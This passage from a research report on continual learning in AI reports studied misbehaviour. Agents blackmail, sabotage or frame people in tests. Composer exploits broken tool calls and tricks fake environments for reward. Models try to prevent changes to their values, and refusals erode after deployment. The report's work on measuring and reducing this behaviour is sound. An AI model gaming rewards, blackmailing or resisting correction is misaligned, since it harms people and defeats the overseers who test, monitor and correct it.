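Training can generalise in a good direction too. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied tests in which an AI agent has an opportunity to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took such an opportunity 22 percent of the time. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in similar situations reduced this only to 15 percent. When the examples also included the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3 percent.

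A very different and much smaller dataset, in which Claude advises a user facing an ethical dilemma, worked as well. In a broader audit of misbehaviour, the model trained on it did better than those trained on test-like situations. An important step was having Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act. Without that step, the rate was 19 percent.

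Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories of AIs behaving well. In one experiment this cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, and the benefits of training on such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. They do not claim that these methods would stop a model from learning to exploit a faulty reward, as Cursor's Composer did with its broken tool calls.

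Before the new training, Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI character a name other than Claude. The model may have learned more about how Claude acts than about how it should act whatever its role. If so, a shift in when it regards itself as Claude could change its behaviour even if the values it associates with that name stayed the same.

### Telling the three causes apart

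An experimenter could tell the three causes apart by asking a few extra questions. The table applies this to the coding assistant that released birth dates and postcodes.

| Cause | Repeat the instruction | Ask which columns can identify people | Explain how birth dates identify people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost track of the task | It protects the data again | It answers correctly | It helps, mainly as a reminder |
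| Changed goal | Little effect | It answers correctly, if it is honest | Little effect |
| Changed concept | Little effect | It leaves out birth dates and postcodes | It protects them |

Arike and colleagues used part of this procedure at the end of their hardest trading runs, when they asked each agent what its goal was. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never named the wrong goal, while GPT-4o mini did in a large majority of runs. These answers rule out poor execution alone as the explanation for GPT-4o mini's behavior, but they don't show whether the model had forgotten its goal or replaced it. Repeating the instruction at that point would have helped distinguish the two.

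*Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) compared what agents said with what they did. One agent correctly calculated an average profit, then repeated the calculation until it ran out of turns, which is a clear case of losing track of the task. Another called deleting a patient's record unethical, then read the file and tried to delete the record. That agent had classified the request correctly, so a changed concept doesn't explain its action. The study covered only four tasks and used models from before 2026.

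Menon and colleagues came closest to testing the third cause when they compared two versions of the trading prompt, only one of which said that the budget included stocks the agent already held. GPT-5-mini drifted under the vaguer version but consistently followed the clearer one, which suggests that it had misunderstood what the instruction covered. But the vaguer wording was ambiguous from the start, and the agent had not learned anything that changed the instruction's meaning.

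None of these experiments taught an agent a new concept and then checked how it applied an unchanged instruction. Such a test matters in the refund case, where the agent may have come to value ratings over the company's interests or may have concluded that good service means giving refunds. Removing the memory stops the behaviour under either explanation, so it doesn't show which is correct. A probe could help by tracking the concept directly, although long conversations can reverse the direction it reads.

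### Stability and correction

An agent that never drifts may also be hard to correct. Menon and colleagues point out that deceptive models are currently less dangerous because models don't pursue long-term goals reliably, and that agents more robust to drift might resist changes their developers want to make. Arike and colleagues cite earlier work in which models sometimes tried to prevent changes to their values without being told to. The persistence that Kutasov and colleagues found would also be unwelcome if the training had instilled a mistake.

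Menon and colleagues tested this by changing the goal in an agent's system prompt from profit to low emissions after 15 quarters. They did not announce the change, so the agent had to notice that its instructions no longer matched its history. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately, and the reasoning version of Claude usually did too.

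Qwen3-235B drifted when it inherited GPT-4o mini's drifted history, and it did not adopt a new goal that conflicted with its own history. Imitating past behaviour would explain both results. GPT-5.1 resisted the pressure and the inherited drift but followed the new system prompt, so a model can be stable and still correctable.

An agent needs a way to tell a legitimate correction from pressure. In another test, a user's message contradicted the system prompt. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt every time, while the Gemini models mostly followed the user. Whether following the user counts as drift or as healthy responsiveness depends on who has the authority to change the goal. The trading simulation settles this by giving the system prompt priority. In a real project, a comment about privacy law might come from the company's lawyer or from an attacker, and only the lawyer has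 that authority.

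## Testing, monitoring and regulating a system that keeps changing

In the trading simulation, Qwen3-235B kept to its profit goal when it started fresh but drifted from it after taking over another agent's history. A tester who tried only fresh starts would have missed this. Much pre-release testing has the same weakness, because testers examine a system before it has accumulated any history, and developers then rely on the results for months.

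### How a test result expires

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes how a government institute usually tests a model, M. The developer gives M to the institute, which tests it and reports on its abilities and risks. The developer then decides whether to deploy M. The report is useful because people use the same model that the institute tested. If the model learns during deployment, people use changed versions, M′, then M″ and so on, which the institute has not tested.

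Each level of learning weakens the assumption differently. A frozen system's behaviour depends only on the input, so a tester has to try enough inputs. With in-context learning, behaviour also depends on earlier messages. Testers can't try every conversation, but each new session starts from the same state they started from. A memory store removes that common starting point, because each user's assistant has different notes. But the weights are still M's, so a tester with a copy of someone's notes can reproduce that person's assistant. Once the weights change in use, the tester needs a copy of those as well, and M may no longer be running anywhere.

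The initiative gives the example of a coding assistant that refuses to write malware during testing. After release, the assistant learns from what satisfies its users. Some users object to refusals by saying that they are security professionals who need the code to test their own systems, and many are telling the truth. Over thousands of interactions, the assistant learns that people who object usually have a good reason. It then refuses less often, so the test report is no longer accurate, even though nobody has attacked the assistant.

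The erosion happens whether or not most users are honest. A criminal is as pleased with working malware as a security professional is, and the victims don't rate the answer, so a reward based on user satisfaction favours complying with both.

This scenario is hypothetical, but Shao and colleagues tested a coding agent that also refused far fewer harmful requests after it learned from ordinary software repairs. The learning had changed only the agent's memory.

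Frequent retesting would help, but if the assistant also learns from the test sessions, it may learn to pass tests without becoming safer. Models can already sometimes recognise an artificial setting. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, the research lead for Cursor's Composer 2, says the model sometimes works out that it is in a fake environment and tries tricks there to get a higher reward.

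Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that tests before release already miss abilities that a model gains from better tools, more computing time or restricted data. They describe a shift from asking what a model can do to asking what someone with given resources could get it to do in a given time. For a system that learns, testers also have to ask what that person could teach it.

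### Testing paths instead of snapshots

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose that evaluators study the paths a system can take as it learns. They describe a system at any moment by its behavioural profile, meaning its capabilities (what it can do) and its propensities (what it tends to do, such as refusing certain requests). Learning can change this profile in unexpected ways. In one case they cite, rewarding a "nerdy" personality made a model mention goblins more often. They also imagine a medical system that learns from sympathetic conversations and gets worse at reasoning about patients' privacy.

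To find out which profiles a system can reach, evaluators would run it in a sandbox, a controlled copy of its working environment. For the coding assistant, this might work as follows:

1. The testers start many copies of the assistant, each with its own notes or weights.
2. Each copy works through a long series of sessions. The testers can write the requests themselves, have another model play a programmer who reacts to the replies, or let the assistant choose its next task.
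3. The copies receive feedback and learn from it as they would after release.
4. At regular intervals, the testers switch learning off and run ordinary tests. They might ask for malware, or for a customer file with birth dates and postcodes.
5. They switch learning on again and continue.

Because learning is off during the tests, the assistant can't learn to pass them.

The sandbox records can then train a monitor to forecast how a system will change. Each record contains the system's state at one moment, the interactions that followed, and the profile that the testers measured afterwards. After release, the monitor might warn that one user's assistant is likely to stop refusing malware requests within ten sessions. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite an early example, a statistical model that predicts how a language model's behaviour shifts as evidence accumulates in its context.

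They concede two obstacles that might prove fundamental. One is chaos, in which tiny differences between two systems grow exponentially. Suppose a difference δ₀ grows by a factor g in each session. After n sessions it is

δₙ = δ₀ · gⁿ

As an illustration, if differences in the system's state double each session, and the monitor measures that state to within 0.1 percent and can tolerate an error of 10 percent, its forecasts are useful for between six and seven sessions. Measuring ten times as precisely would add only about three sessions, so better measurement would not help much.

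The other obstacle is that a system may have several attractors, which are patterns of behaviour it settles into and rarely leaves. Every copy in the sandbox could settle into safe behaviour, while some rare history would lead to unsafe behaviour. If 1,000 independent runs all end well, the true share of bad ones could still be as high as about 0.3 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. Among a million users, that would be 3,000 people. The estimate also assumes that the sandbox resembles real use, and an attacker would look for histories it left out.

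In both cases, it is easier to show that the problem exists than to show that it doesn't. Two runs that start almost identically and then diverge are enough to reveal chaos, but no number of runs that stay close together can rule it out everywhere.

Nobody knows how common these problems are in real systems, so Pacchiardi and colleagues want evaluators to start with today's chatbots and agents. They also want developers to design systems that are easier to forecast. For example, an update rule with g below 1 would make differences shrink. At g = 0.9, a difference halves about every seven sessions, so small measurement errors fade, but so does what the assistant learned in early sessions. Other designs limit how much a system can learn before someone checks it, or pause and reverse learning when forecasts become unreliable. All of these measures are voluntary, and Pacchiardi and colleagues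 leave open how regulation might require them.

### A release gate for a model that changes every five hours

Cursor's automated tests of each new Composer checkpoint had to fit into a cycle of about five hours, along with data collection and training. That is enough time to run a coding benchmark or send the model thousands of automated requests for malware, but not for experts to spend weeks trying to make it misbehave or for an outside institute to review it. If a full evaluation takes two weeks, the developer will have released about 67 newer versions by the time it ends.

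Slowing the cycle would make the training less on-policy. Jackson and colleagues expect older data to make training more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. So a developer can't simply train on live use for two weeks and test the result at the end.

A test that fits into the cycle can still miss a slow decline, because small drops are hard to tell from chance. Suppose the coding assistant refuses 98 percent of malware requests, and the gate tries 1,000 new requests on each version. The standard error of the difference between two versions is

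√(2 × 0.98 × 0.02 / 1000) ≈ 0.0063

or about 0.63 percentage points. If the gate blocks a version when its refusal rate is more than two standard errors below the previous one, the measured drop has to exceed about 1.25 points. A version that is really 0.1 points worse will nearly always pass. With 34 releases a week, the refusal rate would fall from 98 percent to about 94.6 percent, and the share of malware requests that succeed would more than double.

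The gate would occasionally block a version during that week, but this wouldn't reveal the trend, because it would block about one version in 44 by chance even if nothing was getting worse. The gate would need about 157,000 requests per version for a true drop of 0.1 points to reach two standard errors.

An easier solution is to compare each version with the last one that testers examined in full. On the same assumptions, the total loss would exceed 1.25 points after 13 releases, or less than three days. The developer could then stop releasing new versions, return to the fully tested one and investigate.

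Neither comparison reveals a problem with a behaviour that nobody thought to test. Cursor found through monitoring that Composer was asking needless clarifying questions, which suggests that its release tests did not check for them. Developers can limit the harm by first releasing a new version to a small share of users, but some faults appear only after such a trial has ended.

### What each tool can inspect

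Release tests are only one way to oversee a changing system. The other tools differ in what they let people examine:

| Tool | What people can examine | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Readable notes | The text that the assistant saved | Whether it follows the text, and anything in its weights |
| Update log | What the system learned from, and when | What that material did to the weights |
| Rollback | Whether a fault disappears in an earlier version | Faults that are older than the saved version |
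| Drift limit | How far the system has moved since its last full test | Large changes in rare cases |
| Probe | Whether a concept is readable in the model's activity | Whether the model uses the concept |
| Visible reasoning | The steps that the model writes out | Steps that it does not write out |

Some of these measures work better together. For instance, a developer can use an update log to find which checkpoint to return to and which users' data to examine. But the log may not be enough to find the cause, since Clarke and colleagues showed that clean data can strengthen the effect of bad data. Rolling back the weights doesn't change the memory store. If the faulty version saved bad advice there, the restored version will read it, so the developer should restore both to the same date.

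A drift limit, one of the Oxford initiative's proposals, would trigger a new evaluation when a system moves too far from the version that testers examined. It is difficult to decide how to measure that distance. One option is the average KL divergence between the old and new models' outputs over a large set of prompts. Suppose training makes the assistant begin 60 percent of its answers with "Sure" instead of 50 percent. If nothing else changes, the divergence is about 0.02 on every prompt, so the average is also 0.02. Now suppose instead that its chance of refusing malware requests falls from 99 percent to 1 percent, and that these requests make up one prompt in 10,000. The divergence on those prompts is 4.5, but the average is only 0.00045. A limit of 0.01 would therefore trigger a new evaluation for the harmless change but not for the dangerous one. Developers need separate limits for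 the behaviours that matter most, and they have to decide in advance what those are.

Like tests, monitors that read a model's visible reasoning can go out of date. Pacchiardi and colleagues note that a monitor tuned to the released version may raise false alarms about tasks the system has since learned to handle, and miss new kinds of failure. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that the most capable models are becoming harder to oversee.

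### Whether probes survive further training

The Oxford initiative hopes that researchers will be able to check a model's internal mechanisms after each update. If they had identified, say, 50 features that make a model refuse dangerous requests, they could examine those features instead of trying large numbers of prompts. They might also notice damage before the model's behaviour changed. But the initiative acknowledges that current methods assume a fixed model, and that there are no mature methods for tracking a feature as a model learns.

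The available evidence is indirect, and most of it is discouraging. When Sturgeon and colleagues trained a model to play historical characters, some forms of training changed a truth probe's readings much more than prompts had. That could mean the model's representation of truth had changed, or that the probe no longer tracked it. In the orbit experiments of Internò and colleagues, fine-tuning on narrow data removed much of a small network's encoding of speed and distance, which left little for a probe to detect. Lampinen and colleagues saw a probe's readings reverse within a conversation, without any training. None of these studies measured how many times a large commercial model could be updated before a probe for refusals stopped working.

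A developer could measure this by keeping a fixed set of labelled examples, such as requests that the model should and should not refuse. After each update, the developer would test the old probe on these examples and train a new one on them. If the old probe fails and the new one works, the information is still there but has moved, and the new probe can replace the old one. If both fail, the model no longer represents the distinction in a form that a simple classifier can detect. The developer would then have good reason to stop releasing updates until someone has found out why.

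The developer would still have to check that the system uses the distinction, by altering the activity that the probe reads. This takes more work than running a probe, but automated checks on a few important concepts might fit into a five-hour cycle.

### What counts as a new system under EU law

Regulators have to decide when a changed system needs a new assessment. The EU AI Act places its strictest requirements on high-risk systems, which include certain uses in recruitment, education, critical infrastructure and medical devices. A coding assistant is not normally high-risk. But *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) explains that if a company turns a general-purpose assistant into a tool that ranks job applicants, the tool becomes a high-risk system and the company takes on the legal duties of its provider.

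A high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment, which checks whether it meets the Act's requirements. It needs a new assessment after a substantial modification. The Act defines this as a change after release that was not foreseen or planned for in the first assessment, and that either affects whether the system meets the requirements or alters its intended purpose.

The Act makes an exception for systems that continue to learn. According to the European Commission's online text of *Article 43*, changes do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the first assessment and included them in the technical documentation. *Recital 128* describes such learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". Schnurr adds that the changes must stay within the limits set by the risk assessment.

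Schnurr's main example is a retailer that buys a system for screening job applications. If the retailer starts using it to evaluate existing staff for promotion and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates, it has probably made a substantial modification. It is less clear whether retraining the system every year on the latest applications also counts, because this may change how accurate it is for different demographic groups. Whether a change counts depends largely on what the first assessment anticipated, so providers have a reason to describe future changes broadly.

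A provider that releases new versions every five hours could try to use the exception by documenting its update procedure, tests and limits in advance. This would be easier for a system with one measurable task, where the provider can promise to keep the error rate below 2 percent, for example. A general assistant would be harder to document because the provider can't list in advance the concepts that the assistant will form from its users' work.

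Assessing each system separately can also miss problems that arise when one system uses another's output. Schnurr imagines a hospital where one system estimates patients' surgical risk and another uses the estimate to decide when to raise an alarm on the ward. The maker of the risk system releases a planned update that improves accuracy for elderly patients. The distribution of scores then differs from the one the alarm system was tested on, so the alarm system may perform worse even though nobody has changed it.

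Another rule concerns feedback loops, in which a system's outputs affect the data it learns from. Suppose a recruitment system favours graduates of one college. The employer hires more of them, so the next round of training data contains more successful employees from that college, and the preference grows. Under the European Commission's *Article 15*, providers of high-risk systems that continue to learn must eliminate or reduce the risk of such loops as far as possible, and address any that remain.

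The requirements for high-risk systems don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, and it took effect on July 27, 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The main dates are now:

| Systems | Date |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses on the Act's own list, such as recruitment and education | December 2, 2027 |
| AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices | August 2, 2028 |
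| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | August 2, 2030 |

Other high-risk systems placed on the market before the rules apply are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. In June 2026, the Commission was still preparing its guidelines on substantial modification. Schnurr suggests that the guidelines should list changes that do and don't qualify, as existing EU guidance on medical software does.

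### Modified general-purpose models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Its duties then cover only the modification. Freshfields reports that if the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for models that pose systemic risks and a third of 10²³ for others.

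Most fine-tuning falls far below this. Suppose the original training took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, which puts the threshold at 10²⁵. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, so fine-tuning a model with 100 billion weights on 5 billion tokens takes

6 × 10¹¹ × 5 × 10⁹ = 3 × 10²¹ operations

This is less than a three-thousandth of the threshold. The rule spares small companies a lot of paperwork, but computation is a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed. Shao and colleagues saw safety decline over only 200 training steps.

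The threshold does not apply to the original developer. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), which summarises the Commission's guidelines, any further training by that company, before or after release, is part of the same model's life cycle and never creates a new model. A developer that retrains its own model on data from live use therefore keeps its existing duties, however much it retrains.

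### Change control plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also lets manufacturers describe changes in advance, by including a predetermined change control plan in their application to sell a medical device. The FDA's guidance asks for a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one. Congress wrote this option into law in December 2022.

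The FDA had already accepted such a plan for Caption Guidance, which it authorised in February 2020. This software tells medical staff how to move an ultrasound probe to capture images of the heart. Its task is narrow, and experts can judge whether the images are good enough for a diagnosis. A manufacturer can therefore set a clear test that every update has to pass, but there is no single test of this kind for a general assistant.

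### When the learning is in the notes

The EU's rules for high-risk AI systems do not depend on whether the weights change. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines an AI system as one that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", without specifying where the adaptation takes place. The Commission considers the AI Act's definitions sufficient to cover AI agents. Schnurr lists new data sources and revised system prompts among the changes that could affect compliance.

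Learning stored in notes could therefore count under the Act. Suppose a recruitment agent writes itself a rule to prefer applicants who reply within an hour. Its weights don't change, but the rule could disadvantage applicants who care for children. If the provider did not foresee such rules in the first assessment, the rule might amount to a substantial modification. If the provider did foresee them and limited what the agent could save, the exception for systems that continue to learn might apply. This is an interpretation of the Act's wording, and the Commission's guidelines could differ.

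The threshold for general-purpose models is based on training computation. Writing notes involves no training, so an agent could add to its memory store for years without bringing its owner any closer to the threshold. US law on change control plans refers to changes to a device, which could in principle include changes to its stored notes as well as its weights.

None of these rules requires a new test of an ordinary coding assistant after a year of note-taking. The company that uses the assistant can still run one if it can copy the memory store. The company would load the copy into a separate session, ask for a customer file with birth dates and postcodes, and compare the reply with the reply from the same model without notes. If only the assistant with the notes releases the file, the company can remove notes one at a time until it finds the ones that caused the release.

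## What is likely to be deployed by 2030

During 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI improved their assistants' notes, while models whose weights change for each user remained rare. How long such models stay rare depends on research progress and the cost of serving personal weights. The accuracy of earlier predictions gives some idea of how far to trust new ones.

### How earlier predictions turned out

The best-known prediction is from Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, who said that "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026, as quoted in Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. gu-log's *Anthropic Researcher's Bold 2026 Prediction* attributes the statement to the No Priors podcast and quotes Douglas talking about "next year", so he probably made it in late 2025, although it spread in early 2026.

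Whether Douglas's prediction was right depends on what counts as satisfying. If an assistant only has to get better at a job through its own notes, he was roughly right. Claude, for example, got much better at answering a series of database questions by using its notes. If a general model has to absorb experience into its weights without losing older abilities, the prediction will almost certainly fail, with less than four weeks of the year left. In July, 极客公园's *Sutton、OpenAI 联创押注的持续学习，有中国团队带着模型进场了* (2026) reported that no team had a deployed model that could complete the full cycle of acting, finding a useful signal in the results and writing it back into its weights. Cursor's Composer came close, but people ran the training, and it covered only coding.

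Other predictions are harder to score. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in August 2025 that there was some evidence that continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems". Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, thought the field was "three or four or five" big papers away. Neither gave a date. gu-log attributes another forecast for 2026 to unnamed Google DeepMind researchers.

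In June 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" and, according to Transformer, did not expect a solution within the next few years. His forecast has held for a year and a half. On November 24, 2026, he still said in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) that models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result. The most modest prediction, that written memory would become quite useful over 2026 and 2027, came from the essay *Prosaic Continual Learning* and has done best so far.

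### What personal weights cost to serve

A company can improve an assistant's notes without changing how it serves the model. Personal weights are less efficient to serve, because a server works efficiently only when many users share the same weights. To produce a token, the server reads weights from memory and does arithmetic with them, and reading is the slow part. If many users are waiting, the server can use batching, which means reading each weight once and using it for all of them.

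Inkling, an open-weight model that the company Thinking Machines released in July 2026, has 975 billion weights and uses 41 billion of them for each token. Suppose a server can do 600 arithmetic operations in the time it takes to read one weight, and each weight needs two operations per token. A lone user then occupies the server for the time it takes to read 41 billion weights, but uses only 2/600, or one three-hundredth, of its arithmetic capacity. Different tokens use different parts of the model, so filling that capacity takes a batch of about

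300 × 975/41 ≈ 7,100

simultaneous streams of text. This leaves out the memory that each user's context takes up. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, from August 2026, Patel estimates an efficient batch at more than 2,400 for another model, DeepSeek V3. A person with a private copy of the weights might pay a penalty of a hundredfold or more. A large company could generate enough traffic to fill a batch on its own.

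Small adapters avoid most of this cost, because the server can still share the original weights. Macaron V1, from the Chinese laboratory Mind Lab, adds four adapters of 1 billion weights each to a fixed model with 744 billion. Its adapters are for different kinds of task, but a company could use the same design for different users. At one byte per weight, 1,000 users would need:

| What each user has | Memory for weights |
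|---|---|
| The shared model, with personal notes as text | 744 GB |
| The shared model and a personal adapter of 1 billion weights | 1,744 GB |
| A personal copy of the whole model | 744,000 GB |

Even these adapters would more than double what the server has to read if all 1,000 users were active at once, so personal ones should be smaller, which may be possible. According to 极客公园, *LoRA Without Regret*, by John Schulman of Thinking Machines, found that adapters match full training in most work done after a model's initial training. In reinforcement learning, even the smallest possible adapter was enough. Fireworks AI can already host hundreds of adapters on one model and choose between them for each request.

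Schulman's result doesn't show that a small adapter could hold years of experience. *Transformer* compares adapters to sticky notes in a cookbook, which can correct recipes but can't turn the book into a motorcycle repair manual. An adapter also works only with the model it was trained on. *Prosaic Continual Learning* points out that people with personal weights would have to retrain them for each new model, whereas a new model can immediately read the old model's written notes.

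Personal weights can also save money, because a model that has learned something doesn't have to process it again. The start-up Engram trains adapters for teams and works with Notion, Microsoft and Harvey. Its co-founder Dan Biderman says in Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning* that this can cut token use a hundredfold, and that some answers need 100 tokens where a leading model would use 100,000. These figures are weak evidence because they come from an interview with a founder, but they allow a rough calculation.

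Training takes about three times as much arithmetic per token as reading, so training an adapter on 50 million tokens takes as much as reading 150 million. If the adapter saves reading 100,000 tokens per question, it makes up for the computation used in training after 1,500 questions. A team of 50 people who each ask ten questions a day would reach that number in three days. One person would need five months, by which time a new model might have made the adapter obsolete. Providers can also reduce the computation needed for rereading by storing part of the results, which would lengthen both periods. Organisations are therefore likely to get their own adapters before individuals do.

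### Reasons for delay and for haste

Privacy is one reason for companies to wait. An adapter trained on a team's documents might reveal one member's salary to another, and deleting the document that listed the salary would not remove it from the adapter. Customers may also refuse to let a supplier train on their work. In Sequoia Capital's *Continual Learning*, Arjun Karanam of the start-up Trajectory discusses how agents could learn from interactions without training on customer data. Patel expects developers to offer discounts to customers who allow training, and perhaps to withhold the best models from those who refuse.

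Liability is another problem. If a personal model gives harmful advice after a customer has corrected it for six months, the developer and the customer can each blame the other. Bing Liu, a computer scientist who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that when several learning systems run in parallel, "you don't really know who's making the mistakes". The risk grows if the developer merges what different users have taught their models, because a malicious user could then plant a hidden fault in everyone's model.

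Rollback is also a problem. A developer can switch off a faulty adapter, but a customer who has relied on it for months then loses the useful things it learned.

The main argument for haste is that notes can't convey every skill. Patel imagines a line of students who have never played the saxophone. Each tries it once, then writes notes for the next. However long the line, no notes would let the last student play well at the first attempt. Patel thinks many jobs depend on skills like this.

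The comparison is convincing for physical skills but less convincing for office work, where a model starts with most of the abilities it needs. A new employee who already writes well can learn a lot from a company's style guide. But the hidden-grid experiments showed that models often fail to use a pattern they have picked up from examples unless someone states it. If nobody can put a company's way of working into words, training may be the only way to teach it.

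Developers also have a commercial reason to hurry. Customers can now switch easily between AI companies, but replacing a model that had learned their business for months would be like replacing an experienced employee. Patel notes that Anthropic used its Mythos model internally for four months before releasing it, and argues that a developer would lose four months of learning from users with such a delay. The advantage of learning from users may shrink with scale, though. In an earlier passage quoted by Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel expected the first 1,000 AI consultants to learn a lot from their work and the next 1,000 to learn less.

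### Better notes, trained weights or a new algorithm

*Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that longer context windows and better notes will be enough. It gives the example of a model with a million-token context window that keeps half free for the current task. If the model does ten tasks a day and saves 1,000 tokens from each, the other half fills up in 50 days, or in 500 days if it saves only 100 tokens per task. A new model that can compress the old notes and hold more of them will probably arrive before then.

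The essay also suggests using reinforcement learning to teach models to write notes. One copy of the model would do a task and write notes, and other copies would use them on later tasks. The reward would be the later copies' scores minus a penalty for the length of the notes. About a tenth of the later tasks would be unrelated to the first, so the model would also learn when to ignore its notes. The essay reports no test of this method.

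Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, has also argued that scaling up present systems will produce something indistinguishable from human continual learning. Mind Lab objects that a model can have information in its context without mastering the pattern behind it, and that as stored information grows, it takes more compute to read and is more likely to contradict itself. Mind Lab would keep facts in notes and train only stable, recurring behaviour into the weights.

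Patel and the founders of Engram also think that models have to learn from experience by updating their weights. Engram builds on existing training methods, but its founders say that research breakthroughs are still needed. Mind Lab has used reinforcement learning to train an adapter for a trillion-weight model with about a tenth of the compute that full training takes. It also trained 198 adapters for one smaller model, changing only the order of the data and which parts of it counted. A single adapter solved 36.4 percent of a set of competition maths problems. A majority vote among all the adapters solved 48.7 percent, compared with 43.8 percent for repeated answers from one adapter. Varying the training histories therefore improved accuracy more than repeated sampling did, but the experiment doesn't show that the adapters could keep learning for years.

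Long sequences of updates are still a problem. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, which Patel (2026) hosted in September, Charlie O'Neill spoke from his experience of training models at the company Baseten. According to 张 in *我们距离RSI还有多远*, he said that supervised fine-tuning and on-policy distillation (training a model on its own answers to match a teacher's predictions) both cause catastrophic forgetting after hundreds of small updates. Reinforcement learning preserves old abilities better but adds little new knowledge because it changes the weights so little. Beren Millidge, of the company Zyphra, added that a model trained indefinitely eventually stops improving, which is why developers still start again with new ones.

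Finding useful experience is a separate problem. A start-up called Induction Labs let a model choose what to explore and trained it on the results. IBTimes UK's *David Li's AI Experiment Let the Model Choose What to Explore* (2026) reports that the model beat GPT-5.6 Sol on a benchmark involving a terminal, the text window for typing commands to a computer. The result comes from a single benchmark and doesn't show that the model could keep learning after release.

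Richard Sutton and Khurram Javed think the current approach to AI needs a new learning algorithm. Constantin (2026) reports in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* that they left Keen Technologies, game developer John Carmack's AI company, in July 2026 to found Oak Lab. Sutton's former student David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, has founded another company on a similar premise, according to 钟 (2026) in *年近70，强化学习之父Sutton创业成立Oak Lab，向LLM范式宣战*.

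In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Javed argues against existing methods. Cursor could update its models because it pooled data from many users. Most agents have only one stream of experience, and a naive update on a single example damages what the model already knows. Javed also argues that someone who wants to teach a model something specific shouldn't have to compete with 100,000 other users.

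Their main published result is the continual backprop algorithm. Ordinary training starts with random weights and gradually loses their variety. Continual backprop keeps adding new units with random weights, and training then strengthens the useful ones. Sutton would combine this with the separate step sizes planned for OaK, so that most weights barely change when a new example arrives. He hopes for much better continual learning within a couple of years.

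Javed doubts that a company could apply these methods to an existing language model, because the model also has to learn how to learn, starting at the beginning of its training. A developer would need to train a model from scratch, which makes adoption by 2030 less likely. Oak Lab's goal of running a trillion weights on 20 watts looks optimistic too. Sutton counts on efficiency doubling every 18 months and so improving a hundredfold in five to ten years. At that rate, it would improve a hundredfold in ten years but only tenfold in five.

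### Factories and robots

Weight updates are already useful in narrow industrial systems. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) used Bosch data to test models that predict when machines need maintenance. The models had to learn 25 product configurations as they entered production over five years, without forgetting the earlier ones. The machines generated too much data for Bosch to keep it all and retrain from scratch. Continual-learning methods cut cost-related measures by more than 40 percent compared with the alternatives. MVTec, which makes software for factory cameras, introduced a continual-learning feature in 2026, according to Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (2026). A factory avoids many of the problems that a general assistant would have because it owns its data and can measure its errors.

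Robots have more to gain from learning during deployment, but they are harder to update safely. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel argues that robotics is mainly a problem of algorithms. People quickly learn to do useful work with existing robots by remote control, so the hardware is good enough. But robots learn much less efficiently than people, so developers have to collect data in a thousand homes to teach them to fold laundry.

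Better training before release could solve that without any learning in the home. Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, expects robots to do simple tasks like folding laundry at roughly human speed by 2027 (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Researchers are still working on adaptation during use. NYU CDS's *The CDS Monthly Research Feature* (2026) describes a world model that responds during planning when, for example, an object is lighter than expected.

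### Six forecasts

The probabilities below are this report's own judgement. A forecast counts as correct only if public documentation confirms it. "Leading developer" means Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

The greatest uncertainty is how soon AI will speed up AI research. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects systems as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. Those systems might then find the missing algorithm themselves. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, expects much faster engineering but no dramatic change in the nature of the models. The forecasts give some weight to each view. If Patel is right, the forecasts for 2029 are probably too low.

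1. **By December 31, 2027, all three leading developers sell an agent that reorganises its own notes between sessions: 90 percent.** Anthropic and OpenAI already have versions of this.
2. **By December 31, 2028, a leading developer sells organisations a private adapter that keeps training automatically on their use: 55 percent.** Google already lets customers train adapters for its Gemini models, and large teams could recover the cost quickly. Privacy and liability are the main obstacles.
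3. **By December 31, 2028, a leading developer releases new weights for its main general model, trained partly on live use, at least weekly for three months: 30 percent.** In the September debate, Schulman, Millidge and O'Neill expected the time between releases to shrink from months to weeks, days and eventually hours. But a general model needs far more testing than Composer did.
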